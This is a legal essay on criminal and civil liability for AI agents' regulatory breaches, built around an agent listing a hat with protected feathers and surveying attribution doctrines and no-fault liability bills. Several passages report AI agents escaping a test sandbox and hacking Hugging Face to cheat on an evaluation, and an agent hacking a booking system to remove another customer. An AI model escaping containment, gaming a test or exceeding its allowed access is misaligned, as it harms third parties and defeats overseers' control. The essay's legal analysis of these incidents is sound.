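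The effect of a warning depends on how specific it is. A standard notice to comply with local laws gives the niece no information about the hat. A message that the feathers are "possibly egret" gives her a suspicion but not knowledge, and she comes closer to wilful blindness if she then avoids checking.

Just Security discusses two cases that show how much the details matter. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), a Californian faced a murder charge after her dogs killed a neighbour, and the evidence included repeated, explicit warnings and about 30 earlier incidents. In the other case, prosecutors charged FedEx over shipments it made for illegal online pharmacies despite several official warnings, but they dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for any particular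 pharmacy.

An agent's silence does not protect the user from the misdemeanour, but a warning before the listing goes up lets her keep the hat and commit no offence. Silence does offer some protection from the felony, within the limits of wilful blindness, so a user might prefer an agent that keeps quiet, and a developer might think that warnings only create evidence.

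## Who answers for what an agent does: user, company, officer or developer

A court can convict the niece only if she offered the hat for sale, whatever she knew about egrets. Her agent wrote and posted the listing, but an AI agent is not a legal person. Gabriel Hallevy, a legal scholar whose work Abbott and Sarch discuss, would prosecute AI systems directly, much as the law prosecutes companies. Current law gives prosecutors no way to do that, so they have to find a human or company that "offered", "shipped" or "filed".

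The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit faced a similar problem in August 2026. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop for its users. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store, and later sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that Amazon would probably lose. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' view that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", which meant that the person who accessed the store was the user.

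That result depended partly on how Perplexity had built the product. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sent pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers and received directions in return, but only the user's own browser communicated with Amazon. The court limited its holding to "access" under the hacking laws and said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. It also worried that Amazon's reading could expose users to prosecution merely for using an AI browser. But if an agent is only a tool, the person using it is usually the next candidate for liability, and many regulatory offences do not require that person to have a guilty mind.

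### Selling through someone else

English courts decided long ago that a shop owner can be the seller of goods without making the sale in person. In *Coppen v Moore (No 2)* (1898), salesmen at one branch sold American ham as Scotch ham, although the owner had told his branch managers not to mention where such hams came from. An Act of 1887 made it an offence to sell goods under a false description, unless the seller could prove what amounted to due diligence. The owner argued that he was not liable for acts he had not authorised. The court held him liable, and Lord Russell, the Chief Justice, described him as "the seller, although not the actual salesman".

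The High Court relied on that decision in *Nottingham City Council v Wolverhampton and Dudley Breweries* (2003). Inspectors had found under-strength whisky and gin in a pub. The brewery owned the pub and the bottles and employed the licensee, but it argued that only a licensee could sell alcohol. The court held that the owner on whose behalf goods are sold can be a seller, as can the person who hands them over. An 1891 decision had already held this of a dairy foreman who supplied watered milk. The prosecution pointed out that if only a licensee could sell alcohol, a brewery would be liable for adulterated lemonade but not for adulterated whisky. Lord Justice Kennedy did not think the ruling placed an unreasonable burden on owners, because they could plead due diligence.

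The wording of a statute can change who is liable. St John's Chambers' *Criminal liability for under age sales* (2018) describes a 2004 case in which prosecutors charged Marks & Spencer and Somerfield over alcohol sales to children. The court held that, under the licensing Act then in force, an owner who employed the licensee was "beyond the reach of the statutory offences". Parliament replaced that Act, and a company that owns the alcohol and holds the premises licence can now be liable, according to St John's Chambers' *Carmarthenshire County Council v Cooperative Group (CWS) Ltd & Tesco Stores* (2007). A court therefore has to interpret each verb in the context of its own statute, and the user of an agent that sells, ships and files may be responsible for some of those acts but not others.

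Attribution is harder when an offence requires a particular state of mind. Court Kutchehry's *Varaj Lall Vs Emperor*, a judgment about a lorry owner whose driver had broken the rules, quotes the traditional English position from *Halsbury's Laws of England* that a servant's state of mind does not make the master criminally liable. But if the offence does not depend on a particular state of mind, the master may be liable for what the servant does in the ordinary course of the job, even if the master knew nothing about it or had forbidden it. A prosecutor of a strict liability offence therefore needs only to attribute an act to the defendant, which courts have done for more than a century, while a crime of intent also requires proof that the defendant had a guilty mind.

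These cases all concerned human staff, whom prosecutors could also have charged. Solicitors Journal's *A drink at the last chance saloon* gives the example of someone who sells alcohol to a child in a park. The seller could be the person who carries out the sale or, if they authorised the sale, the owner of the alcohol. When software carries out the sale, the owner may be the only possible seller.

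### The user

The niece is the easiest of the four parties to hold liable. She used her own marketplace account, had control of the hat and told the agent to sell everything in the house. The bird Act forbids offering protected birds for sale "by any means or in any manner", so its wording does not help her.

The niece's best objection is constitutional. American courts limit when individuals can be punished for what other people do, and the Mondaq article collects several examples. An Iowa appeals court reasoned in 2000 that punishing someone for another person's act violates due process unless the penalty is slight, the conviction carries no damaging stigma and the defendant was at least negligent. The niece faces up to six months in prison and may not have been negligent, so she would have a reasonable argument under that test.

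A prosecutor would answer that those decisions protect people from being punished for someone else's crime, and no other person was involved here. If the agent is a tool, the listing was the niece's own act, just as a hunter who sets a trap has taken whatever it catches, even if he was asleep at the time. This reply is probably right in the simple case, but its strength depends on how much she left to the agent. A trap does only what its owner set it to do, whereas the agent looked through photographs and chose what to sell and how to describe it. A court that accepted the tool argument for every agent, regardless of how much the agent decided by itself, would hold users responsible for choices they had no practical way of making.

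The scope of her instruction would also matter. Suppose she had told the agent to sell only the furniture, and it listed the hat anyway. In the park example, an owner who had not authorised the sale would probably not be a seller, and she could argue the same about herself. *Coppen* is less helpful to her. The ham seller had forbidden the false description, but he had authorised the sale of ham, and that was enough to make him liable. A user who says "sell everything, but don't break any laws" is in much the same position, because she has authorised the sale and only prohibited one way of carrying it out.

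### The business that deploys the agent

Now suppose the house-clearance firm listed the hat. American courts normally hold companies criminally liable through *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) explains that a company is responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their employment and for its benefit. If a clerk had listed the hat, the firm would be liable for the misdemeanour even if neither the clerk nor the managers had heard of the bird Act.

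The doctrine is harder to apply to software. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that an employer is liable under *respondeat superior* only if the employee has committed a wrong. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach at present, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the employer would be liable. O'Keefe is writing about torts, but the argument applies equally to crimes. He proposes placing legal duties on the agents.

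Prosecutors can often avoid this problem when the offence is one of strict liability. The employee who gave the agent its job used a tool to offer the hat for sale, in the course of his work and for the firm's benefit, so his offence is also the firm's. He need not have known about the feathers. This argument gets weaker as the firm automates more. If one agent takes bookings, another values the goods and a third posts the listings, and they have run for months without anyone giving them a task, it may be hard to say which employee offered the hat. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center warns that one agent may divide a task among thousands of others, so that nobody can easily reconstruct who decided what. The prosecutor could still argue, as in *Coppen*, that the firm was the seller because it was selling its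 own stock.

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, has proposed a more direct solution, which Slabe summarises. Diamantis thinks the law's assumption that a company can act only through natural persons is obsolete. Where a firm controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, he would count the system's conduct as the firm's. A prosecutor would then no longer need to find the employee behind the listing. The proposal could also meet O'Keefe's objection if a court treated the listing as something the firm itself did, because the firm has legal duties. If the court instead treated the software as an employee, it would still have to explain how an employee without legal duties can commit an offence.

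Slabe calls the proposal elegant but objects that attribution ignores a company's precautions. If the agent's act is the company's act, a company that screened every listing is as guilty as one that screened none. He notes that most crimes require a state of mind, which an AI system lacks. Diamantis would let courts infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct, but Slabe thinks such a pattern might be hard and expensive to prove. He prefers a new offence of failing to prevent serious harm, with a defence for companies that took reasonable precautions.

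Nobody has to prove a state of mind in the feather case, because the misdemeanour does not require one. The objection about precautions does apply, but it is an objection to the offence itself, since a firm whose human clerk listed the hat would have no due diligence defence under the bird Act either. Where a statute does provide such a defence, as the British food Act does, the firm can still use it when the sale is attributed to the firm. Slabe's objection is much stronger for serious crimes, where a conviction is supposed to mean that the company did something blameworthy.

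Diamantis's test also leaves borderline cases uncertain. The clearance firm directs the agent and keeps the proceeds, so the firm plainly controls the agent and benefits from it. But the developer can change how the agent behaves for every customer and earns a fee for its use. Courts would have to decide how much control and what kind of benefit were enough, and a broad reading could treat the developer as a seller of the feathers too.

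### The English rule for companies

English law has been more reluctant to hold companies responsible for the faults of their staff. The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1972). A Tesco store advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packs and put out full-price ones. A customer was then charged more than the advertised price. The store manager should have noticed the mistake. Tesco relied on a defence for businesses that had taken all reasonable precautions and could show that the offence was due to "another person". The House of Lords accepted that the manager was another person, because he was too junior to count as the company's directing mind, and Tesco was not convicted.

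The offence was one of strict liability, and the manager's seniority mattered only to the defence. Some members of Parliament disliked the outcome this defence could produce. Hansard (1971), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that one asked the government to consider amending the Act. The minister, Mr Ridley, replied that perhaps prosecutors should aim at the guilty person and "not at anyone handy". When an AI agent carries out the act, there may be no guilty person to prosecute.

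The directing-mind test caused more difficulty for crimes of intent, where the prosecution had to prove that someone at the top of the company had the required intent. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that in practice only board members counted. Parliament first created offences of failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion and fraud. In December 2023 it added a broader rule for economic crimes that makes a company guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to every offence from 29 June 2026.

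The new rule is in some respects harsher than the American one. The senior manager need not have meant to benefit the company, so a company could in theory be guilty of a fraud against itself. Good compliance procedures are no defence, although they may lead a prosecutor not to bring charges. It is too early to say how much difference the rule will make. Slaughter and May noted in May 2026 that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 version.

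The senior manager rule does not cover AI agents, because the Act defines a senior manager as "an individual" who plays a significant role in managing or organising the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. An agent that ran all of a company's purchasing would not qualify, even if a human in the same job would. A company could therefore reduce its risk of liability for crimes that require intent by giving a manager's work to software, a result Parliament is unlikely to have intended. This would protect the company much less against strict liability offences such as false labelling, because the company itself sells the goods and the prosecution does not have to prove that a senior manager had a guilty mind.

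### Company officers

American prosecutors can sometimes charge the head of a company personally for violations by its employees, under what lawyers call the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The Supreme Court upheld such convictions in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). Dotterweich ran a drug company that had shipped misbranded and adulterated products, and Park was president of a supermarket chain with rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors did not have to prove that either man had done the forbidden act or known about it. Slabe notes that an officer has a defence if he can show that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

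The clearance firm's managing director could argue that the doctrine developed under federal food and drug law and that a court might not extend it to the bird Act. He could also argue that due process limits the punishment of individuals for what others have done. The Mondaq article cites a 1999 Eleventh Circuit decision that a "responsible relation" to the wrongdoer is not enough in general, although that is very close to the test the Supreme Court used in *Dotterweich*. Courts have tolerated the doctrine for food and drug misdemeanours, perhaps because people who run such businesses know their work affects public health, whereas a man who clears houses has had less warning. The article suggests that legislatures could extend the doctrine to companies that use AI agents, which would at least let officers know in advance whether they could be liable.

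The powerlessness defence would be difficult to apply to AI. An officer might argue that nobody could have prevented the listing because nobody can predict everything a model will do. A prosecutor would reply that the officer could have limited the agent to furniture, required a person to approve each listing or decided not to use the agent. That reply seems right for the managing director, who chose the software and could have stopped using it. It is much less convincing for a branch manager who was told by head office to use the agent and had no access to its settings. If courts took this view, the doctrine would apply mainly to the people who decide how much freedom an agent gets, where it would probably do the most good.

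### Why the developer is hard to reach

The developer may have been best placed to prevent the offence. It could have trained the agent to recognise feathers, or to ask before listing anything that came from a wild animal. But it did not own the hat, had no account on the marketplace and offered nothing to anyone. In the English cases, the sellers were the people who handed over the goods or owned them, and a developer does not easily fit either description. Having some control over how others sell does not always make someone liable either. In St John's Chambers' *Hereford County Council v Bostwick* (2007), the supervisor of licensed premises was not liable for under-age sales that his staff made while he was away.

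A prosecutor might compare the developer to the dairy foreman, who was guilty because he physically handed over the milk. Many agents run on the developer's own computers, so the developer's machines literally posted the listing. The Ninth Circuit left room for this argument when it relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. Eric Goldman, the law professor who published McCarthy's article, comments that the decision invites courts to examine what a provider does for its users, and that a provider who crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line" will become the legally relevant actor. It would be strange, though, if responsibility for selling a hat depended on where the software was running, which neither the niece nor the buyer would know or care about.

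The developer could also rely on the wording of the bird Act, which makes it unlawful to ship protected birds or "cause" them to be shipped but does not mention causing an offer for sale. The developer's lawyers would argue that Congress deliberately covered people who cause someone else's violation only when it involves transport. On that reading, a developer would run a greater risk if its agent also booked a courier to collect the hat.

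Even if the developer did not commit the offence, it might have helped the niece commit it. Federal law punishes someone who aids and abets an offence as if they had committed it. But according to Just Security, the accused must have consciously and culpably participated in the wrongdoing, and mere knowledge or passive involvement is not enough. A developer that had never heard of the hat did not participate in this way. A strict liability offence doesn't require the person who commits it to have a guilty mind, so the niece could be guilty without knowing anything, while the company whose product made the mistake was innocent.

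If a hundred users' agents had listed egret feathers, the developer's managers would know that more probably would. That would still be general knowledge about a product, and the collapse of the FedEx prosecution shows how hard it can be to convict a company even after official warnings. A developer would be at much greater risk if it advertised a setting that ignored wildlife rules, because it would be encouraging the offence.

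California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, defendants can still argue that their conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share the responsibility. A claimant also still has to establish a ground for liability. The law would not affect the feather case, because it concerns civil claims for harm and the niece faces a federal criminal charge for an offence with no injured claimant.

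Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large online platforms to let users delegate their access to AI agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill would move towards treating agents as intermediaries rather than tools, and would require agent providers to follow users' instructions and avoid foreseeable harm. But the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user, or who should bear the loss when an agent does something its user never authorised.

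The Harvard group behind Weinstock's warning proposes to look for the agent's owner instead. It compares AI systems to animals under medieval English law, which held owners responsible for their dogs but held nobody responsible for wolves. The feather agent would be what the group calls a Pomeranian, a low-risk system with a clear owner. This is a sensible way to decide how closely to regulate an agent, but it doesn't settle whether the niece or the developer should answer for it, since both have some claim to be in control of the agent.

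### When the offence requires intent

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out, reached the internet and, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face as part of an effort to cheat on the test. A later investigation by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part, according to Slabe. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed intrusions by their own models.

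Slabe observes that a human who did the same things would have committed a series of crimes. The agents committed none, because they are not legal persons, and it is doubtful whether anyone else did. The hacking law applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was the user of its own tools and had therefore accessed Hugging Face's computers. The same reasoning makes the niece the seller of the hat. That would be enough to establish her misdemeanour, but the prosecutor would still have to show that OpenAI intended the access, and it had been trying to contain the agents. If the hacking law worked like the Act in *Coppen*, OpenAI would be guilty unless it could prove that it had taken enough care.

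The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that existing law may reach further. They point to a clause that punishes recklessly causing damage, and argue that disabling safeguards while leaving a capable model some connection to the outside world could count as reckless. But the clause covers only someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so being reckless about the access is not enough.

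Cohen and colleagues' strongest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris intended his program to spread to other people's computers, so OpenAI's position is different unless a prosecutor can show that its staff knew the agents would probably escape. They accept that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. They advise companies to record their reasons before relaxing a safeguard, because a documented risk assessment would help rebut a charge of recklessness.

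The same gap can protect an ordinary user. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that an Australian asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If he only wanted a place in the class, it would be hard to show he intended the hacking. This may be what Abbott and Sarch call a "Hard AI Crime", a case in which no person is culpable.

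Victims can still bring civil claims, but they may choose not to. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe thinks was rational for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. In August 2026, after fifteen states had demanded records, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection laws. OpenAI may have committed no crime when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, even though the niece could be convicted under settled law without having harmed anyone.

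The table sets out the position of each party if an agent lists the hat and the government charges the misdemeanour.

| Party | Route to liability | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| User (the niece) | She offered the hat for sale, using the agent as a tool | She may never have seen the hat or the listing, and due process limits the punishment of individuals for acts that are not their own |
| Deployer (the clearance firm) | It sold its own stock, or an employee used the agent to offer the hat in the course of his work | *Respondeat superior* requires an offence by an employee, and a heavily automated firm may have no employee connected with the listing |
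| Officer (the firm's managing director) | The responsible corporate officer doctrine | Courts developed the doctrine for food and drugs, and he can plead that he was powerless to prevent the listing |
| Developer | Aiding and abetting, or an argument that its own computers posted the listing | It neither owned nor offered the hat, and a helper must have consciously taken part in the offence |

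## The case for liability without fault

The developer is the hardest party to prosecute over the hat, but it may be easier to sue. Some lawyers and legislators want firms that build AI agents to face civil liability for the harm their agents cause, even when the firms are not at fault. Supporters usually call this strict liability.

Many people who say that developers should be liable do not mean liability without fault. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". But Bessent was defending existing law against proposals for new rules, and that law mostly requires a victim to prove negligence or a defective product. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*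 (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents show who must pay when an agent goes wrong, or how careful a developer has to be.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He spoke at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026, after several developers had disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he told senators that consumer-protection law and state tort law could already support civil claims, but that criminal law would sometimes fail because hacking offences require intent. He also praised the common law as flexible enough to cope with new situations. A statute could still help, because judges adapt the common law one case at a time, and the first victims would have to pay for the litigation that settled the rule.

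### Why supporters would drop the fault requirement

One reason for liability without fault is that victims cannot see how a developer made its decisions. To prove negligence, a claimant usually has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken and show that it would have prevented the harm. The evidence is in training records, test results and internal messages. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, calls this an impossible burden. That is too strong, because civil courts can order a defendant to hand over documents, but few victims could afford the experts needed to interpret them.

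A fault rule may also discourage developers from collecting evidence of their models' dangers. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, pointed out that a company which tests for a danger, finds it and releases the model anyway has created evidence of its own negligence. Under a no-fault rule, the company is liable whether or not it knew of the danger, so testing does not weaken its defence. The victim must still show that the model caused the harm, however, and the developer may hold the only logs that could prove this.

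A second argument is that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost, as economists of law following Guido Calabresi often recommend. The niece would have to study wildlife law to sell one hat, whereas the developer could protect every user by teaching its agent once to recognise protected feathers. The developer also decides what the agent can do and when it must stop. But the Institute complains that developers use their contracts to pass liability to smaller businesses, which cannot repair the underlying model or test it properly.

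The third argument, which the economist Steven Shavell set out in 1980, is about how much of a risky activity a firm undertakes. Suppose a developer could let its agent trade in second-hand medicines. For every thousand sales, the service would earn $80 but cause $120 of harm to other people, even with the best filters worth paying for. Under a negligence rule, the developer meets the standard of care by installing the filters, so it keeps the $80 and the victims bear the $120. Under a no-fault rule, it would lose $40 on every thousand sales, so it would do better not to offer the service. If the remaining harm were only $50, it would offer the service and pay the victims out of the proceeds.

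A court could in theory hold that offering the service at all was negligent, but judges are much more comfortable asking whether a firm should have added a filter than whether its whole business was worth the risk. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger agents pose to third parties. Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues in *'Strict liability'* that a no-fault rule would move the risk from the public to the companies trying to make fortunes from AI.

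Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has developed these arguments furthest. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer could take every precaution a court would recognise and still expose the public to serious risks. He proposed treating the training and deployment of such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. American courts already impose liability without fault for blasting and similar activities that are uncommon and remain seriously risky even when everyone is careful.

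Weil also noticed that compensation alone is a weak deterrent to catastrophe, because a developer that causes one may owe far more than it owns. The threat of paying $500 billion does little to deter a firm worth $50 billion. He therefore proposed additional punitive damages after smaller incidents that could easily have been much worse, without requiring proof of malice or recklessness, so that the firm would pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had money. Courts would find the amount hard to calculate, however, because they would have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that did not happen.

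### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* applies this reasoning to the largest developers. It is a template that the Institute published in July 2026 for state legislatures, with a blank for the state's name, and it has no force until a legislature enacts it. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not have to decide the point themselves. A developer would be liable "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent" if its model caused any of the following:

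- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial physical injury or illness in at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of an asset whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

For deaths and injuries, claimants could count the harm from a single event or from all of a developer's models over twelve months. A fault that killed two people a week would therefore reach the threshold within a year.

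The bill covers developers that have conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. The bill puts the figure in brackets, so a state could change it. The Institute's summary applies the threshold to the model, but the bill applies it to the developer. A developer that had once exceeded the threshold could therefore be liable for a smaller model, if that model was general-purpose and capable of catastrophic harm. This difference will matter more if developers learn to build powerful models with less computation.

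A developer could not defend itself by showing that its model acted autonomously or contrary to its design, or that the developer followed industry practice. It could still dispute causation or argue that its contribution was too remote. If several developers helped build the model, the victim could recover the full amount from any one of them, who could then seek contributions from the rest. Victims would have six years from discovering the injury to sue. The state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the violation disrupted critical infrastructure.

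The bill would exempt businesses that only deploy or resell a frontier model, along with cloud providers, universities and ordinary users. It would also void any contract requiring them to cover a developer's liability under the bill. Because the exemption covers only liability under the bill, it would not protect the niece from a charge under the bird Act, even in a state that had adopted the bill in full.

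### The CLAIM Act and other federal proposals

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It targets developers whose agents cause harm. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes those claims as actions for damages. The draft therefore aims to compensate people harmed by an agent rather than to punish the agent's breach of a regulation.

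A discussion draft invites comments before a member formally introduces a bill. By early December, attention in Congress had moved towards checking models before release. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) identify three serious bills on frontier AI, including Trahan's own FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. A liability rule could operate alongside such a regulator, but none of the three bills makes liability its main mechanism.

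Other bills use the phrase "strict liability" more narrowly. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would allow claims for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a product in a "defective condition". Drug and Device Law (2025), a blog by product-liability lawyers, notes that the defect must make the product unreasonably dangerous. For a strict liability claim, the claimant need not prove that the developer was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective. It would be hard to say whether not knowing an obscure regulation makes an agent defective, since no agent knows every rule and a court would have to decide how much legal knowledge buyers are entitled to expect.

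The Future of Life Institute's (2026) companion bill on product liability takes a similar approach to less catastrophic harm. It treats a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model, unless someone else has substantially and unforeseeably altered the model. It would let courts consider an agent's human control mechanisms when deciding whether the model was defective. A developer whose agent never let users check a listing would be more exposed to liability under this bill than under the Institute's catastrophe bill, but only if someone was harmed.

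### The problem of harm

The feather listing falls outside most of these proposals because there may be nobody with a loss to sue over. Any encouragement it gives poachers is spread across a market, so no individual can claim compensation for it.

If agents listed a million protected items in a year, it would be a serious failure of wildlife enforcement, but the total harm would still fall far short of the Institute's thresholds because the listings would not kill or injure people or damage property. LawAI, a legal research institute, has recommended a still narrower rule, which would make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argues that the people who create such extreme risks should bear the cost, and that small, hostile actors rarely have enough money to compensate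 their victims. These reasons have little bearing on the listing of a protected item such as a hat.

Lowering the harm threshold would not solve the problem either. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, counts financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical injury. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. The draft would cover far more everyday mistakes, but only those that caused one of these harms.

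The niece might be that person. If a court fined her $5,000, she could ask the developer to reimburse her for a loss its agent had caused. Courts are often reluctant to let offenders pass on their punishment, but they have made exceptions for people who were not morally at fault. In *Osman v J Ralph Moss Ltd* (1970), the English Court of Appeal let a motorist recover a fine for driving uninsured from the insurance brokers whose negligence had left him without cover. The niece's position would be similar, and a no-fault rule would spare her from proving negligence. However, she is the agent's user, so a law written for third parties might not help her. She would also have no loss to claim until she was prosecuted, and prosecutors rarely pursue such cases. If no users are charged, the developer pays nothing, even if its agent lists many hats.

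### A no-fault rule for regulatory breaches

A rule for the feather case would need to depend on the breach itself. A legislature could make the developer pay a fixed civil penalty whenever its agent did something that would be a strict liability offence if a person did it. The regulator collecting the penalty would not have to prove that anyone had suffered a loss or been careless. The rule could exempt a user who gave an ordinary instruction and had no reason to expect the breach.

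American law already attaches fixed sums to some breaches. For example, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets people who receive certain unlawful calls claim $500 for each one without proving any financial loss. But private enforcement would work badly in the hat example, because federal courts require a private claimant to show a concrete injury. The recipient of an unwanted call has at least suffered a nuisance. A public agency would not have to show such an injury.

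The legislature would also have to set the penalty, because there would be no damages to measure. In the standard economic model, the penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. If each feather listing did $5 of harm by supporting the market for poached birds, and officials detected one listing in twenty, the penalty should be $100. The $5 would be difficult to estimate, and the legislature would need a separate estimate for mislabelled marbles, late filings and every other breach it wanted to cover. A single penalty for all breaches would be simpler, but it would be too high for trivial mistakes and too low for dangerous ones.

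None of the bills discussed above contains such a rule. The closest proposal is *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*. It would treat whoever runs a model as having done whatever the model does, in both criminal and civil law. If an offence required intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it. If Anthropic ran its Claude model on Google's computers, Anthropic would be responsible, but a person who ran a downloaded model at home would be responsible for what it did. So if the niece's agent ran on its developer's system, the developer would be treated as having offered the hat for sale, and a court could convict the developer of the misdemeanour without asking what the AI intended. Diamantis's proposal on attribution could lead to the same result.

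Most commenters on the post were unpersuaded by its argument for criminal liability. One said that he should pay the medical bills if his dog bit someone, but that it would be absurd to treat him as if he had bitten the victim on purpose. Someone replied that an AI agent resembles an employee more than a dog. Another commenter said that prosecutors seldom charge a company over a single act by a junior employee, and asked for a case in which criminal liability would add anything useful to existing remedies. The answers included stealing a competitor's research and crashing a car, but the victims in those cases could sue. An obscure regulatory breach would have been a better example, since there may be no victim to bring a claim. Even that example supports a civil penalty on the developer more than a criminal conviction, because the penalty could encourage the same precautions without the stigma.

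### Objections and replies

Careful firms pay less in total than careless ones under a no-fault rule because they cause fewer accidents, although critics complain that the rule makes both pay alike. If a careful developer's agents cause ten injuries costing $50,000 each and a careless rival's cause a hundred, the first pays $500,000 and the second pays $5 million. This reply to the critics is weaker when liability begins only at a high threshold. Under the Institute's catastrophe bill, a developer whose models caused 99 deaths and no other qualifying harm would pay nothing, though other law would still apply, while one more death would make it liable for all 100. The reply is also weaker for criminal offences, because a careful firm that commits fewer of them still gets a criminal record.

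No-fault liability could also deter useful work. Pearson (2026), writing in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that AI models are so complex and unpredictable that the law should give their end users a "negligence shield", partly to encourage development that benefits society. A legislature could protect users while holding developers strictly liable, but the concern applies to developers too. Users keep much of the value a developer's product creates, so a developer that must pay for all the harm may abandon services that do more good than harm. Supporters can reply that governments could subsidise especially valuable services instead of leaving victims uncompensated. This is reasonable in principle, but legislatures find it easier to create liability than to calculate the matching subsidy. Several Republicans at the September hearing also worried about falling behind China, and a domestic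 liability rule might make that more likely if foreign developers could avoid it.

Small businesses could not bear the cost of a catastrophe, so the Institute would exempt them and hold the largest developers liable. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder to deal with because their developers may earn nothing from later use and cannot recall the copies. The Institute would hold these developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release, including harm from modified versions. Supporters could say that a developer should think harder about releasing something it cannot recall. But the bill also makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm" caused by their models, without mentioning foreseeability or the five-year period, so a court would have to decide whether the narrower clause limits the general one.

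The forum post instead places responsibility on whoever runs the open model, rather than on its developer. A person running an agent at home would then be criminally liable for what the agent did. As one commenter noted, that person could set up a limited company to run the agent. The company might have no assets to pay a penalty, and the developer would have no extra reason to make the model safer.

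For regulatory breaches, the most important objection is that a developer cannot foresee every user's local law. Harm-based rules mostly avoid this problem because a broken leg is an injury everywhere, whereas the same hat may be legal to sell in one country and illegal in another. Supporters can reply that a developer can pay for breaches without predicting each one. An insurer sets premiums by estimating how many houses will burn down, without knowing which ones. The developer could similarly include expected penalties in its price, or withdraw the agent from types of sale that produced too many penalties.

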